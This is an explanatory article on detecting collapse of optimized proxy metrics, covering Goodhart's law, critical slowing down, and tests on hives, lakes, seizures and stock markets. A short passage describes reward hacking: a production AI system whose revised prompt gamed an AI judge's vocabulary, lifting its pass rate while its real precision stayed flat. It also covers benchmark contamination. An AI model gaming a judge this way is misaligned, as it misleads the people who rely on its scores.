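# Warning signs before an optimized metric collapses

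## What it means for an optimized metric to collapse

A proxy metric is a measurable quantity that people optimize in place of their actual goal, called the target. For example, clicks stand in for what readers find useful, and a reward score stands in for the quality of a language model's answers. Organisations use proxies because the target is usually slow or expensive to measure. Proxies often work well enough, but sometimes they collapse, which means that the proxy or the target falls by a large amount, and quickly compared with earlier changes.

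Facebook's News Feed is an example of a proxy diverging from its target. Posts that drew many clicks appeared higher in the feed and reached more people, which rewarded publishers for "click-bait", headlines that urge people to click without telling them much about the story. Yet *News Feed FYI* (El-Arini and Tang, 2014) reported that when the company surveyed users, 80% of the time they preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read the article before clicking. Facebook responded by adding other measurements to the ranking, including whether readers came straight back after clicking and how many of those who clicked went on to like, discuss or share the story.

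YouTube had a similar problem. In 2011 its engineers told a recommendation algorithm to maximize clicks, and the surge in views felt at first like a success, according to Business Insider. In *Why We Focus on Watch Time* (2012), YouTube conceded that its system had rewarded videos for attracting clicks rather than for keeping viewers engaged, and switched to watch time. Watch time was also a proxy, and by 2016 the company was adding viewer surveys and "like" buttons to gauge satisfaction. Fortune (2019) described a further measure called "quality watch time".

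### Goodhart's law

The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, whose memoir *Whither Now?* (1997) describes how it began. Around 1970, at the Bank of England, he estimated how much money people and firms would hold at given levels of income and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used it to argue for replacing direct limits on lending with control through interest rates. The change took effect in 1971. Within a couple of years, the relationship had broken down for broad money, which includes interest-bearing bank deposits, but still held for narrow money.

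Goodhart saw something similar in most developed countries, where such relationships became unreliable between 1972 and 1974. The worst breakdown almost always affected whichever measure of money the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. In a joking footnote for a 1975 conference, he wrote that when a government relies on a statistical regularity "for control purposes, that regularity will collapse". He explained the British case by arguing that banks, now free to compete, offered such high deposit rates that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had borrowed. Broad money grew far faster than incomes warranted. Critics blamed loose monetary policy instead.

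The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar form, which is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies this to AI benchmarks, arguing that as developers tune their models to a test, the score increasingly measures how well the models have been tuned to it.

A correlation between a proxy $M$ and a target $V$ describes the cases used to compute it. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, a positive correlation in some reference sample does not establish that the policy with the highest expected $M$ also has the highest expected $V$. For example, among ordinary headlines, the ones with more clicks may well lead to better articles. But ranking by clicks gives publishers a reason to write headlines that were rare in the sample, and the old correlation carries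 no information about those.

### An imperfect proxy need not fail

Optimizing a flawed proxy does not always lower true quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a simple counterexample in which the proxy reward equals the true reward plus a constant, $\hat{R} = R + c$. The proxy is wrong about every option but still ranks them all correctly, like a restaurant guide that gives every restaurant half a star too many. Choosing the best-scoring answer from a growing pool therefore cannot cause a systematic decline in true quality. The damage comes from errors that favour some options over others, such as the extra clicks that a vague headline gets.

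Even errors of that sort can persist without any collapse. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users, whose feeds were more likely to amplify posts that clashed with their stated values than posts that matched them. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 2,000 Bluesky users to different feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. Compared with a chronological feed, ranking by engagement raised moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Participants' posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly. After the election, people whose feed toned down extreme posts enjoyed the platform more than people on the engagement feed. Despite this measurable gap,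 nothing collapsed, though eight weeks is a short time for harm to accumulate.

How hard someone optimizes also matters. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, in a simplified setting, that even a proxy carrying little information about the true goal can improve on the status quo if the optimizer's abilities are limited enough. It also finds that a sufficiently capable optimizer causes a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information.

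Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that, for general-purpose AI under strong optimization, performance on the true goal will plausibly fall by default, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Their argument depends on the lack of a mathematical description of the error between proxy and goal. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone can calculate the breaking point beforehand, but a weaker reason to think that measurements taken during optimization will give no warning.

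### Three events that share a name

People use the word "collapse" for at least three different events, and a warning sign for one may be useless for another.

In mass churn, many users or customers stop using a service within a short time, and the proxy itself falls because clicks and views drop with them. The drop is easy to notice, but the numbers may look healthy until the week this happens, because people who are tired of a service can keep clicking until the day they leave.

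Reward hacking looks quite different from the outside. A trained system earns high reward in ways that fail the intended task, so the proxy climbs while the target stagnates or falls. Wahi writes the case of an actual decline as two inequalities. If $\hat{J}_t$ is the system's average proxy reward after optimization step $t$, and $J_t$ its average true reward, then

$$\hat{J}_{t+1} > \hat{J}_t \quad \text{and} \quad J_{t+1} < J_t.$$

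The metric and the target often rise together for a while and then diverge, a pattern that researchers call over-optimization. The target can also stay flat while the metric rises. In one production system that Wahi describes, a revised prompt used the vocabulary that an AI judge preferred. The share of the system's stated reasons that the judge passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. The score can rise whether the system is improving, staying the same or getting worse, so someone has to measure the target separately.

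A metric can collapse because people stop believing that the proxy measures anything worth knowing, even if neither the proxy nor the goal has changed. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, became a standard test of AI coding ability after OpenAI published it in August 2024. The best score was still rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, when OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would stop reporting scores on the test. Engineers had audited 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models did not solve consistently, and found material faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Every leading model that the company tested could also reproduce the original fix or exact details of the wording for some problems, which indicated that it had seen them in training. The slowdown in progress had raised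 the suspicion that something was wrong with the test, but people had to read the problems to identify the faults.

If a feed grows steadily less useful while clicks rise, users may eventually leave, and then clicks fall too. Someone who cares about the target, usefulness, would call its decline the collapse, while someone worried about mass churn would call it a possible early warning. A claim that "the collapse was foreseeable" is therefore unclear unless it specifies which quantity fell.

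### Before, during and after

Economists sort indicators by when they move. *LEI for the U.S. Inched Down in December* (2024), a monthly release from the Conference Board, an American think tank, reports an index for each group. Leading indicators, such as building permits, new orders and share prices, tend to turn before the economy does, and the combined leading index tends to turn around seven months ahead. Coincident indicators, such as payroll employment and industrial production, turn with the economy. Lagging indicators turn afterwards and help confirm what has happened.

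For an online service, the number of people active today is a coincident indicator of mass churn. Income from annual subscriptions is a lagging one, because people who have stopped using the service keep paying until their renewal date. The share of readers who come straight back after clicking a link could be a leading indicator, but only if it changes reliably before the collapse and early enough to act on. Even an indicator with a long track record can be wrong. In the same release, the Conference Board expected US output to shrink in the second and third quarters of 2024, but it grew in both.

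Predicting a collapse also differs from detecting it quickly. Suppose users begin to leave in large numbers on 11 March. An alarm on 1 March predicts the collapse with a lead time (the interval between warning and collapse) of ten days, while an alarm on 13 March detects it two days late. Detection may be enough when the damage is reversible. A developer who notices that a revised prompt has made a system worse can restore the old version the same afternoon, but it is harder to win back users who have moved to a rival service.

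### Counting the alarms

Suppose a warning rule watches 1,000 online services for a year, and 20 of them collapse. The base rate, meaning how often collapses occur among the watched cases before taking any warning into account, is 2%. The rule's record might look like this:

| | Collapsed | Stayed healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 | 98 |
| No alarm | 4 | 882 |

The 98 alarms for healthy services are false alarms, and the 4 collapses without an alarm are missed alarms. The rule catches 80% of the collapses and wrongly flags only 10% of the healthy services, but about six in seven of its alarms are false because collapses are rare. If 200 of the 1,000 services collapsed instead, a rule with the same two percentages would raise 160 correct alarms and 80 false ones, so two-thirds of its alarms would be correct.

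Most indicators give a number, and somebody has to choose the threshold for raising an alarm. A lower threshold misses fewer collapses but produces more false alarms. The AUC ("area under the curve") summarizes performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that an indicator ranks a random collapsing case above a random healthy one. If two collapsing services score 9 and 5, and three healthy ones score 7, 4 and 2, the collapsing service scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the indicator ranks the healthy case higher more often than not.

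A high AUC can mislead because it does not reflect the base rate or the lead time. The rule in the table has an AUC of 0.85, counting ties as half, whether 2% or 20% of the services collapse. An indicator that ranks every case perfectly, but only an hour before the users leave, is of little help to anyone who needs a month to fix the product.

### Three questions for any signal

Research on honey bees offers a useful way to examine a proposed warning sign. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) asked whether temperature records from inside hives could show that a colony was heading for collapse. They considered whether the mechanism could produce the signal (dynamical plausibility), whether the signal can be measured in the available data (detectability), and whether it separates the cases that collapse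 from those that do not (predictive utility). A signal can pass one of these tests and fail the next, as it largely did for the bees.

The mechanism matters because a warning sign can appear only if something changes before the collapse. If publishers adopt click-bait gradually, readers' irritation has time to build and could show in how quickly they return from a link. A fault that becomes public overnight leaves no time for such a sign to develop. Theory predicts certain statistical signs when a system drifts slowly towards some kinds of tipping point, a threshold past which it moves by itself to a different state. Proverbio and colleagues caution that sudden shocks and rapid changes may not produce those signs.

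Warning signs can also be hard to measure. Records have to be frequent, long and clean enough, and seasonal swings or random noise can hide a signal or look like one. Hive temperature is also only a proxy for the strength of the colony, which trained observers can check only by inspecting the combs at night. Data on users can be just as indirect. For example, a satisfaction survey inside an app reaches only the people who still open it.

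We can't judge whether a signal separates failing cases from healthy ones unless the data include healthy cases. Anyone who looks back at a failed service will find some curve that bent before the end, but the same bend may have occurred in dozens of services that survived. The bee researchers set the stricter standard that a signal should provide information beyond what ordinary changes in the system's condition give. For a website, an elaborate statistic would have to give better warning than a plain count of how many people came back this week.

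## Why recovery slows before some tipping points

Suppose a discussion site usually gets 100,000 posts a week, and a public holiday cuts one week's total to 90,000. On a healthy site, the shortfall might shrink by about two-thirds each week and be almost gone after a month. Near some kinds of tipping point, the same shortfall would take months to fade. This slower recovery is called critical slowing down, and most of the statistical warning signs that researchers have proposed for sudden collapses are based on it. It is appealing because an observer could tell from the site's ordinary ups and downs that the threshold is getting closer, without knowing where it is.

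The idea came from the physics of magnets, as Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026) recount in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*. Wissel extended it in 1984 to the kind of threshold described here, and ecologists and climate scientists have since done most of the work on it.

### The fold

The simplest model of such a threshold is the fold, in which a stable state and an unstable one move together, meet and disappear. Let $x$ be the level of activity, measured from a convenient zero, and let $m$ be the margin that remains before the threshold. The model is

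$$\frac{dx}{dt} = m - x^2.$$

Activity stays constant where $x^2 = m$, at $x = \sqrt{m}$ and $x = -\sqrt{m}$. Just above $\sqrt{m}$ the right-hand side is negative, so activity falls back, and just below it activity rises again, so this state is stable. The state $-\sqrt{m}$ is unstable, and once activity drops below it, activity keeps falling. The two states merge when $m$ reaches zero, and no steady state exists when $m$ is negative. The equation describes only behaviour near the threshold. In a real system the fall would eventually stop, for instance when the site is nearly empty.

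To find the speed of recovery, write $x = \sqrt{m} + u$, where $u$ is a small disturbance. Then

$$\frac{du}{dt} = m - (\sqrt{m} + u)^2 = -2\sqrt{m}\,u - u^2.$$

If $u$ is small, $u^2$ is much smaller and we can drop it. What remains is exponential decay, $u(t) = u(0)\,e^{-kt}$, with the recovery rate

$$k = 2\sqrt{m}.$$

The recovery rate is 2 when $m = 1$ and 0.2 when $m = 0.01$, so recovery is 10 times slower when the threshold is 100 times closer. Because the rate is proportional to the square root of the distance to the threshold, most of the slowing comes late. Halfway to the threshold, the system still recovers at 71% of its original rate.

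The distance between the stable state and the point of no return is also $2\sqrt{m}$. As the margin shrinks, a smaller push is enough to cause a collapse, and the effects of earlier pushes last longer.

### Two signals in the noise

Isolated disturbances with a clear beginning and end are rare. A real site gets a constant stream of small ones, such as news events, outages and school holidays. We can add them to the model as random pushes of strength $\sigma$:

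$$du = -k\,u\,dt + \sigma\,dW,$$

where $dW$ stands for noise that is independent from one moment to the next. This gives two quantities that an analyst can compute without ever watching a single recovery.

One is the lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between successive measurements. After an interval $\Delta$, a fraction $e^{-k\Delta}$ of the present deviation remains and the rest of the next measurement is fresh noise, so the autocorrelation equals $e^{-k\Delta}$. The other is the variance. Random pushes add $\sigma^2$ to it per unit of time, while recovery removes $2k$ times whatever variance there is. The two balance when

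$$\mathrm{Var}(u) = \frac{\sigma^2}{2k}.$$

As $k$ approaches zero, the autocorrelation approaches 1 and the variance grows without limit.

Consider weekly activity on a site whose recovery rate starts at 1 per week. If the pressure on the site grows until the rate is 0.1 per week, the model gives these values along the way:

| Share of the distance to the threshold covered | Recovery rate (per week) | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Variance, relative to the start |
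|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.49 | 1.4 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.61 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 0.10 | 0.90 | 10.0 |

A rise in autocorrelation from 0.37 to 0.90 would be easy to detect, but it is complete only when 99% of the margin has gone. An alarm that leaves time to act has to detect a smaller rise, such as from 0.37 to 0.60 about three-quarters of the way to the threshold. The standard error of an autocorrelation $\rho$ estimated from $n$ points is roughly $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)/n}$. If an analyst compares one year of weekly data with a later year, each has 52 points, and the standard errors are 0.13 for the first year and 0.11 for the second. The standard error of the difference is 0.17, so the rise of 0.23 is only about 1.4 standard errors. A healthy site would show a rise that large by chance about one time in ten.

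More frequent measurement helps only up to a point. Daily counts would bring the same change to about 2.0 standard errors, and continuous measurement to only 2.1. A site that takes about a week to recover has a limited number of separate ups and downs in a year, however often the analyst measures it. With weekly data, the analyst would need more than two years in each window to reach two standard errors.

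The variance doubles over the same stretch. This change is slightly easier to detect, at about 1.9 standard errors on a logarithmic scale. But stronger random shocks can also double the variance, even if recovery does not change.

### From a time series to an alarm

Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, set out the procedure that most later studies follow. They demonstrated it on a simulated population, slowly raising the harvest until the population collapsed at around step 970 of 1,000.

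The researchers first removed the trend by drawing a smooth curve through the data and keeping only the deviations from it. They did this because a steady decline in activity, or a seasonal cycle, makes neighbouring weeks resemble each other and so raises the autocorrelation whether or not recovery has slowed. They then computed the autocorrelation in a window covering half the series, or 485 points, and recomputed it each time they moved the window forward by one point, until it reached the end. The result was a new series showing how the autocorrelation changed over time.

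Kendall's tau measures how consistently the new series rose. Across all pairs of values, it is the share in which the later value is higher minus the share in which it is lower. For the four autocorrelations 0.37, 0.45, 0.41 and 0.60, the later value is higher in five of the six pairs and lower in one, so tau is 4/6, or 0.67. A series that always rises has a tau of 1, and one without a trend has a tau near 0. The simulated population had a tau of 0.94.

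Finally, they checked whether chance could explain the result. They generated 1,000 artificial series with the same short-term correlations as the data but no approaching threshold, and ran the whole procedure on each. At most one in a thousand matched the rise in autocorrelation. The rise in standard deviation was weaker evidence, because about 7% of the series matched it. This was a favourable case, with a known collapse and 970 evenly spaced observations. Collecting that many weekly observations would take more than 18 years.

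The analyst has to make a choice at almost every step. A smoothing curve that follows the data too closely removes the slow fluctuations that carry the signal. Dakos and colleagues found this for the standard deviation, whose trend turned negative at some settings. Estimates are noisy if the window is short and slow to show a change if it is long. Some analysts use an expanding window, which keeps all the old data as new points are added. This makes the estimates steadier, but Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes warn that years of healthy data can then dilute a recent change.

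The window also affects what a given tau means. Successive windows share almost all their points, so their autocorrelations are almost the same, and the computed series drifts smoothly and can rise for a long time by chance. Chen, Ghadami and Epureanu (2020), in *Practical Guide of Using Kendall's τ*, simulated 400 series under constant conditions. They found that a tau that ranked in the top 10% when the window covered 5% of the series ranked only in the top 40% when it covered half. Applying the textbook significance test for tau to such overlapping windows would therefore produce far too many false alarms. The artificial series of Dakos and colleagues avoid this error because they are analyzed with the same windows. Chen and colleagues recommend a quicker correction, which adjusts the test for the correlation between successive values.

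They also simulated systems that really were approaching a threshold, and thinned the data. With 2,000 observations or more, tau was usually positive. With 200 or fewer, it was about as likely to be negative as positive. Four years of weekly data is only 208 observations. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) reached a similar conclusion by fitting both a stable model and a deteriorating one to data and simulating 500 series from each. The tau values from the two models overlapped extensively, so no alarm level would separate the models well.

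With so many settings available, an analyst who already knows that a service failed can usually find a combination that produces a strong trend. The trend is much stronger evidence if the analyst chose the settings beforehand, or if it appears across a wide range of settings.

### What a platform would need

The theory applies only to services whose activity reinforces itself. On a discussion site, people post because others will read and reply, so both busy and quiet sites stay that way. (A later section covers chains of departures, which have their own dynamics.) People use an online tax calculator for their own reasons, regardless of who else uses it. If it gets worse, its use will probably decline in proportion, and there is no threshold to approach.

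Self-reinforcement must also be strong enough to create two stable states under the same conditions. Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, use a standard equation with this property:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 3x - x^3 + \lambda.$$

For a platform, $x$ could measure activity relative to a middling level, and $\lambda$ could measure how favourable conditions are. When $\lambda = 0$, the platform can be busy at $x = 1.73$ or quiet at $x = -1.73$. As conditions worsen, activity in the busy state falls towards $x = 1$. When $\lambda$ drops below $-2$, the busy state disappears and activity falls to about $-2$. Returning $\lambda$ to 0 does not bring the users back, because the quiet state disappears only when $\lambda$ rises above $+2$. If activity on a real platform recovers as soon as the company reverses an unpopular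 change, that is some evidence against a second stable state.

The remaining condition is that a slow pressure pushes the system towards the threshold while much faster noise disturbs it in both directions, according to Global Tipping Points (2023), a report on thresholds in nature and society. For the site in the example, shocks should last hours or days, recovery should take about a week, and the pressure, perhaps a growing number of advertisements, should build over years. If shocks last as long as recovery, the autocorrelation partly measures the shocks. A site that discusses the news could show rising autocorrelation only because news stories had begun to run for longer. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) notes that such changes can raise both variance and autocorrelation in systems with no tipping point.

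Whether recovery slows or speeds up before a collapse depends on the mechanism. In the fold, the forces that restore activity weaken, so recovery slows. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe models in which pressure instead narrows the range from which the system can recover while the restoring forces grow stronger. Recovery then speeds up before the collapse, and variance and autocorrelation fall. Slowing can also precede gradual, harmless changes. *Early warning signals* (2013) concludes that slowing alone cannot serve as evidence of a coming shift, and that some shifts occur without it.

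### Tipping without slowing

The derivation above assumed that disturbances are small and that the system closely follows the state they disturb. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* that the first assumption fails when chance fluctuations carry a system into another state, and the second fails when pressure changes too quickly. Large outside shocks also violate the first assumption.

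In the fold model, any single push larger than $2\sqrt{m}$ causes a collapse, however healthy the system was. For example, a government might block a site overnight, or a payment company might stop serving it. Past fluctuations contain no information about such decisions. *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026) found slowing in most of the students it studied, but notes that a student who leaves after a family event may disengage too fast for a signal to appear. Several moderate shocks can have the same effect as a large one if each arrives before the system has recovered from the last.

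A chance jump needs no unusual event. Small random pushes sometimes happen to point the same way for long enough to carry the system past the point of no return. When the noise is weak, the average waiting time for this in the fold model is approximately

$$T \approx \frac{\pi}{\sqrt{m}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{8\,m^{3/2}}{3\,\sigma^2}\right).$$

When $m = 0.25$, the recovery rate is at its starting value of 1 per week. If $\sigma^2 = 0.05$ per week, the average wait for a collapse is about 95 years. If $\sigma^2$ doubles to 0.1, the wait drops to about three and a half years. The recovery rate has not changed, so the autocorrelation stays at 0.37. The variance doubles, which Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes treat as a false alarm because the threshold is no nearer. But a collapse is now much more likely, so an alarm would be useful to someone who cares about the collapse and not its mechanism.

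The ecologist John Drake suggested that another pattern, seen in the records of systems that had jumped by chance, might help forecast such jumps. In *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), Boettiger and Hastings used simulations to show that the same pattern precedes any large random excursion, even in systems with only one stable state, which have no other state to jump to. The pattern forms about as fast as the excursion itself.

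Random shocks can also tip a site early when a threshold really is approaching. With $\sigma^2 = 0.05$, the average wait for a jump falls from 95 years to roughly two once the site is halfway to the threshold, where the autocorrelation is only 0.49. A site under slowly growing pressure would probably jump long before its autocorrelation approached 0.90, so the clear signal in the table can appear only when shocks are very small. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, describe this as a race against the clock.

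Pressure that changes too quickly can also cause a collapse without any threshold in the level of the pressure itself. Let $x$ be the amount of work that a forum's volunteer moderators can handle and $p$ the amount of spam, and suppose that

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = m - (x - p)^2.$$

For any constant amount of spam, moderation settles at $p + \sqrt{m}$ and recovers from disturbances at the rate $2\sqrt{m}$. More spam does not slow its recovery. Now let spam grow at a constant speed $r$. The gap $y = x - p$ follows

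$$\frac{dy}{dt} = (m - r) - y^2,$$

which is the fold again, with $m - r$ in place of $m$. When $r$ is smaller than $m$, the moderators lag slightly but keep up. When $r$ is larger, no steady gap exists and they fall further and further behind. If a wave of spam suddenly starts growing at that speed, the earlier record looks healthy because recovery was healthy. In this model a warning would appear only if the growth itself accelerated gradually, so that $r$ crept up towards $m$.

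How fast the pressure rises matters even when it crosses an ordinary threshold. Pavithran and Sujith (2021), in *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals*, tested this in a metre-long air duct containing an electrically heated wire mesh. At a certain heating power, the air in the duct suddenly begins to oscillate violently. This transition is not a fold, but recovery slows before it too. They raised the voltage at several constant speeds and found that autocorrelation rose well before the oscillations began, while variance rose at about the time they started. The faster the voltage increased, the shorter the warning became, following an inverse power law. They concluded that at very high speeds the warning might come too late to act on.

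### When other variables hide the signal

The fold model has one variable, but a platform has many, and an analyst rarely knows which of them is close to the threshold. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen examined what happens when the measured quantity $Z$ mixes a variable $X$ that is approaching a fold with a variable $Y$ that fluctuates steadily and has nothing to do with it:

$$Z = \cos(\theta)\,X + \sin(\theta)\,Y.$$

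The angle $\theta$ describes how far the measurement points away from the variable in danger. If $X$ and $Y$ are independent, the variances add:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Z) = \cos^2(\theta)\,\frac{\sigma^2}{4\sqrt{m}} + \sin^2(\theta)\,\mathrm{Var}(Y).$$

The first term still grows without limit as $m$ approaches zero, so the signal eventually appears unless the measurement misses $X$ entirely. However, the second term can mask it until very late.

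For example, suppose that a site's total traffic combines a community in trouble with a large, steady flow of visitors from search engines, and that the community accounts for a tenth of the variance at first. An analyst raises the alarm when the variance is 50% above its starting level. If the analyst measured the community alone, this would happen after the site had covered 56% of the distance to the threshold. If the analyst measured total traffic, the community's variance would have to reach six times its starting level, which happens only after 97% of the distance. The warning from autocorrelation is delayed in the same way, because the autocorrelation of $Z$ is an average of the two variables' autocorrelations, weighted by their shares of the variance.

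An analyst who equates total traffic with the community will also overestimate how much margin remains. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen conclude that the absence of a signal should not count as evidence that a system is far from a transition. The signals are therefore more informative when they appear than when they don't.

Measuring closer to the part of the system in danger would help. Hastings and colleagues recommend choosing a quantity that differs clearly between the system's present state and the boundary it would have to cross. For a discussion site, this might be how quickly newcomers get replies. But choosing that quantity requires already having a good idea of how the site would fail.

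### Forecasting the date, and cascades

In principle, an analyst could use slowing to predict when a collapse will come, as well as to warn that one is coming. In the fold, the recovery rate $k$ and the margin $m$ are related by $k^2 = 4m$. If pressure uses up the margin at a constant pace, $k^2$ falls linearly and reaches zero at the threshold. For example, if $k^2$ falls from 1.00 to 0.75 in a year, extending the line gives a collapse three years later. An analyst can estimate $k$ from the autocorrelation $\rho$, as $-\ln(\rho)/\Delta$.

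Ashwin and colleagues tested such forecasts on simulations of the two-state equation. They ran it 1,000 times with random noise, choosing the pressure so that about half of the runs crossed the threshold, and computed the forecasts' AUC. The forecasts distinguished runs that crossed from runs that didn't well when the threshold was close and the forecast covered a short period. Their skill dropped quickly at longer range, even though the simulated system satisfied the theory's assumptions.

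Extending the line also assumes that the pressure will continue as before. In another set of simulations, the pressure rose towards the threshold and then eased off, sometimes without crossing it. The measurement was correct because recovery had slowed, but the forecast could be wrong because the collapse never came. A company that notices the trouble and reduces its advertising would produce the same pattern.

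The most serious failure in the study involves what Ashwin and colleagues call an accelerating cascade, in which a slow "upstream" system drives a "downstream" system that reacts twenty times faster. Both were fold systems with small noise and slow outside pressure, so one might expect both to give warnings. When the upstream system's effect on the downstream one was proportional to the upstream system's state, forecasts for the downstream system retained some skill, but less than those for the upstream system.

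The researchers then changed the connection so that the upstream system put pressure on the downstream one only while the upstream system was tipping. The downstream system could then collapse during the upstream collapse. Forecasts made before the upstream collapse began were no better than random guesses, because the downstream system had not yet come under growing pressure and its recovery had not slowed. Any warning could last only about as long as the upstream collapse. Ashwin and colleagues compare this to the Greenland ice sheet, which would disturb the ocean circulation most while it was collapsing, because it would then release the most fresh water into the North Atlantic.

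A small business that sells through a large social network could be in a similar position. Its own sales might look healthy until the network began to fail, and any useful warning would be in the network's data. Watching only the network can also miss a collapse. Hastings and colleagues describe cases in which the upstream system never tips but passes on enough pressure to tip the downstream one, so the upstream records show no warning.

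## How slowing-down signals have performed on real data

Slowing-down signals have worked best in experiments, where researchers deliberately and slowly push a system towards its threshold. Much of the interest in them goes back to *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), in which the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues argued that the signals hardly depend on the details of a system's mechanism. If so, the same statistics might work in very different systems. Dai and colleagues (2012) then reported signs of lost resilience in laboratory populations before they collapsed. Carpenter and colleagues gradually increased the pressure from predatory fish in a Wisconsin lake until it shifted to a different state. Variance and autocorrelation rose as the shift approached, according to Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes.

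Experimenters know what is pushing the system and can push it slowly enough for the theory to apply. They can also repeat the experiment and report every run. Someone watching a system in ordinary use usually has one record and has to guess what is driving it.

### Honey bee colonies

Proverbio and colleagues tested the signals on ten hives in northern Italy in 2018. They left five hives untreated, so that *Varroa* mites, the parasites behind most colony losses, infested them naturally. They treated the other five, which were 4 km away, for mites. Four of the untreated colonies collapsed, while the fifth and all the treated colonies survived. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes from August to November, and observers estimated the number of bees about once a month.

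The researchers first checked whether theory predicts slowing in this case by analyzing three mathematical models of a bee colony. In each model, a rising death rate among foraging bees shrinks the colony steadily until it reaches zero at a critical death rate. Recovery slows before this threshold too, even though it isn't a fold, where the healthy state would vanish suddenly.

Next they simulated a colony at ten levels of forager mortality and tested whether variance and autocorrelation rose with mortality. With one year of data at each level, no lasting trend was statistically significant. The trends became significant at about 1,600 days per level, or roughly 44 years of data in total. Trends were also easier to detect in the simulation than they would be in a real colony, because it had no seasons and used the exact number of bees.

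Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the real hives, but they also rose in surviving colonies. The table shows the AUC for daily average temperatures and the original readings.

| Indicator | Daily averages | 20-minute readings |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Only the plain mean, which should fall as a colony weakens, beat guessing in both datasets, and ten hives are too few to establish even that. If each hive contributes one score, an uninformative indicator's AUCs would scatter around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.2, and every AUC in the table is within one standard deviation of 0.5.

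Proverbio and colleagues also used the mean as an alarm. They chose the trend strength that best balanced missed and false alarms as the threshold, and raised the alarm once a hive's trend had exceeded it for five days in a row. With daily averages, the alarm went off in two of the four colonies that collapsed and in all six that survived. With the 20-minute readings, it went off in all ten, so a beekeeper who relied on it would have treated every hive. Some alarms came several weeks before the hive's temperature changed abruptly, and the researchers suggest that an imperfect alert a month early could still be useful to a beekeeper.

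The failure was partly seasonal, because every hive's temperature changed abruptly at some point, usually around mid-October, whether or not the colony later died. Temperature was also a poor proxy for the number of bees, since in some hives it stayed stable from August to October while the colony shrank. Some jumps in variance and autocorrelation occurred on days when the researchers had adjusted the sensors.

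### Lakes, seizures and stock markets

Lakes should suit the method better, since ecologists treat the change from clear to murky water in shallow lakes as the standard example of a fold. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, used plankton records from nine lakes around the world. They first identified which abrupt changes looked like real threshold crossings. The plankton had to change suddenly over time, respond suddenly to a small change in the environment, and cluster around two distinct levels. Only four of the 18 groups (plant and animal plankton in each lake) met all three criteria.

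The lake data included 44 series that led up to a threshold crossing and 242 that did not. The test favored the indicators because, for each method, it used the way of removing trends and seasons that worked best on the lakes with a crossing. Even so, most indicators did no better than chance. The best method combined several kinds of plankton and classified yearly series correctly with a probability of 0.71, but the uncertainty interval ran from 0.47 to 0.87. On monthly data, its probability was 0.59. The usual procedure, which moves a window along a single series, had a probability of only 0.29 on yearly data.

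Researchers had repeatedly claimed to find slowing before epileptic seizures. Wilkat, Rings and Lehnertz (*No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures*, 2019) tested this on more than 2,000 hours of recordings from electrodes inside the brains of 28 patients, who had 105 seizures in total. They compared the four hours before each seizure with the rest of the recording. To rule out chance, they repeated the comparison 19 times with shuffled seizure times, and counted a brain site only if the real times gave a stronger result than every shuffled set.

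About one in seven of the 1,647 sites passed this test for each indicator, but at most of those sites, variance and autocorrelation were lower before seizures, which points to faster recovery. Two or three patients showed slowing, at 1–2% of their sampled sites. Wilkat and colleagues also found that both indicators followed a strong 24-hour rhythm, probably because of sleep. An analyst who looked only at the hours before a seizure could easily mistake part of that rhythm for a warning.

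Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical*, examined three American and two European stock indices before crashes such as those of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008. Of the two signals, only variance generally rose, while autocorrelation showed weak trends or none. They concluded that the markets had not been approaching a threshold and that random shocks had probably grown stronger instead. Stronger shocks produced the same pattern in their simulations.

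Guttal and colleagues then searched 115 years of the Dow Jones index for every strong rise in variance, including those far from any crash. They found 16, matched nine to a crisis, and counted the other seven as false alarms. One of the nine matches is doubtful because the signal ended in May 1927, more than two years before the crash of October 1929, and an investor who sold on it would have missed most of the boom. Counting it as a false alarm makes the record eight successes and eight false alarms. Another signal began in December 1995 and lasted until the crash of 2000.

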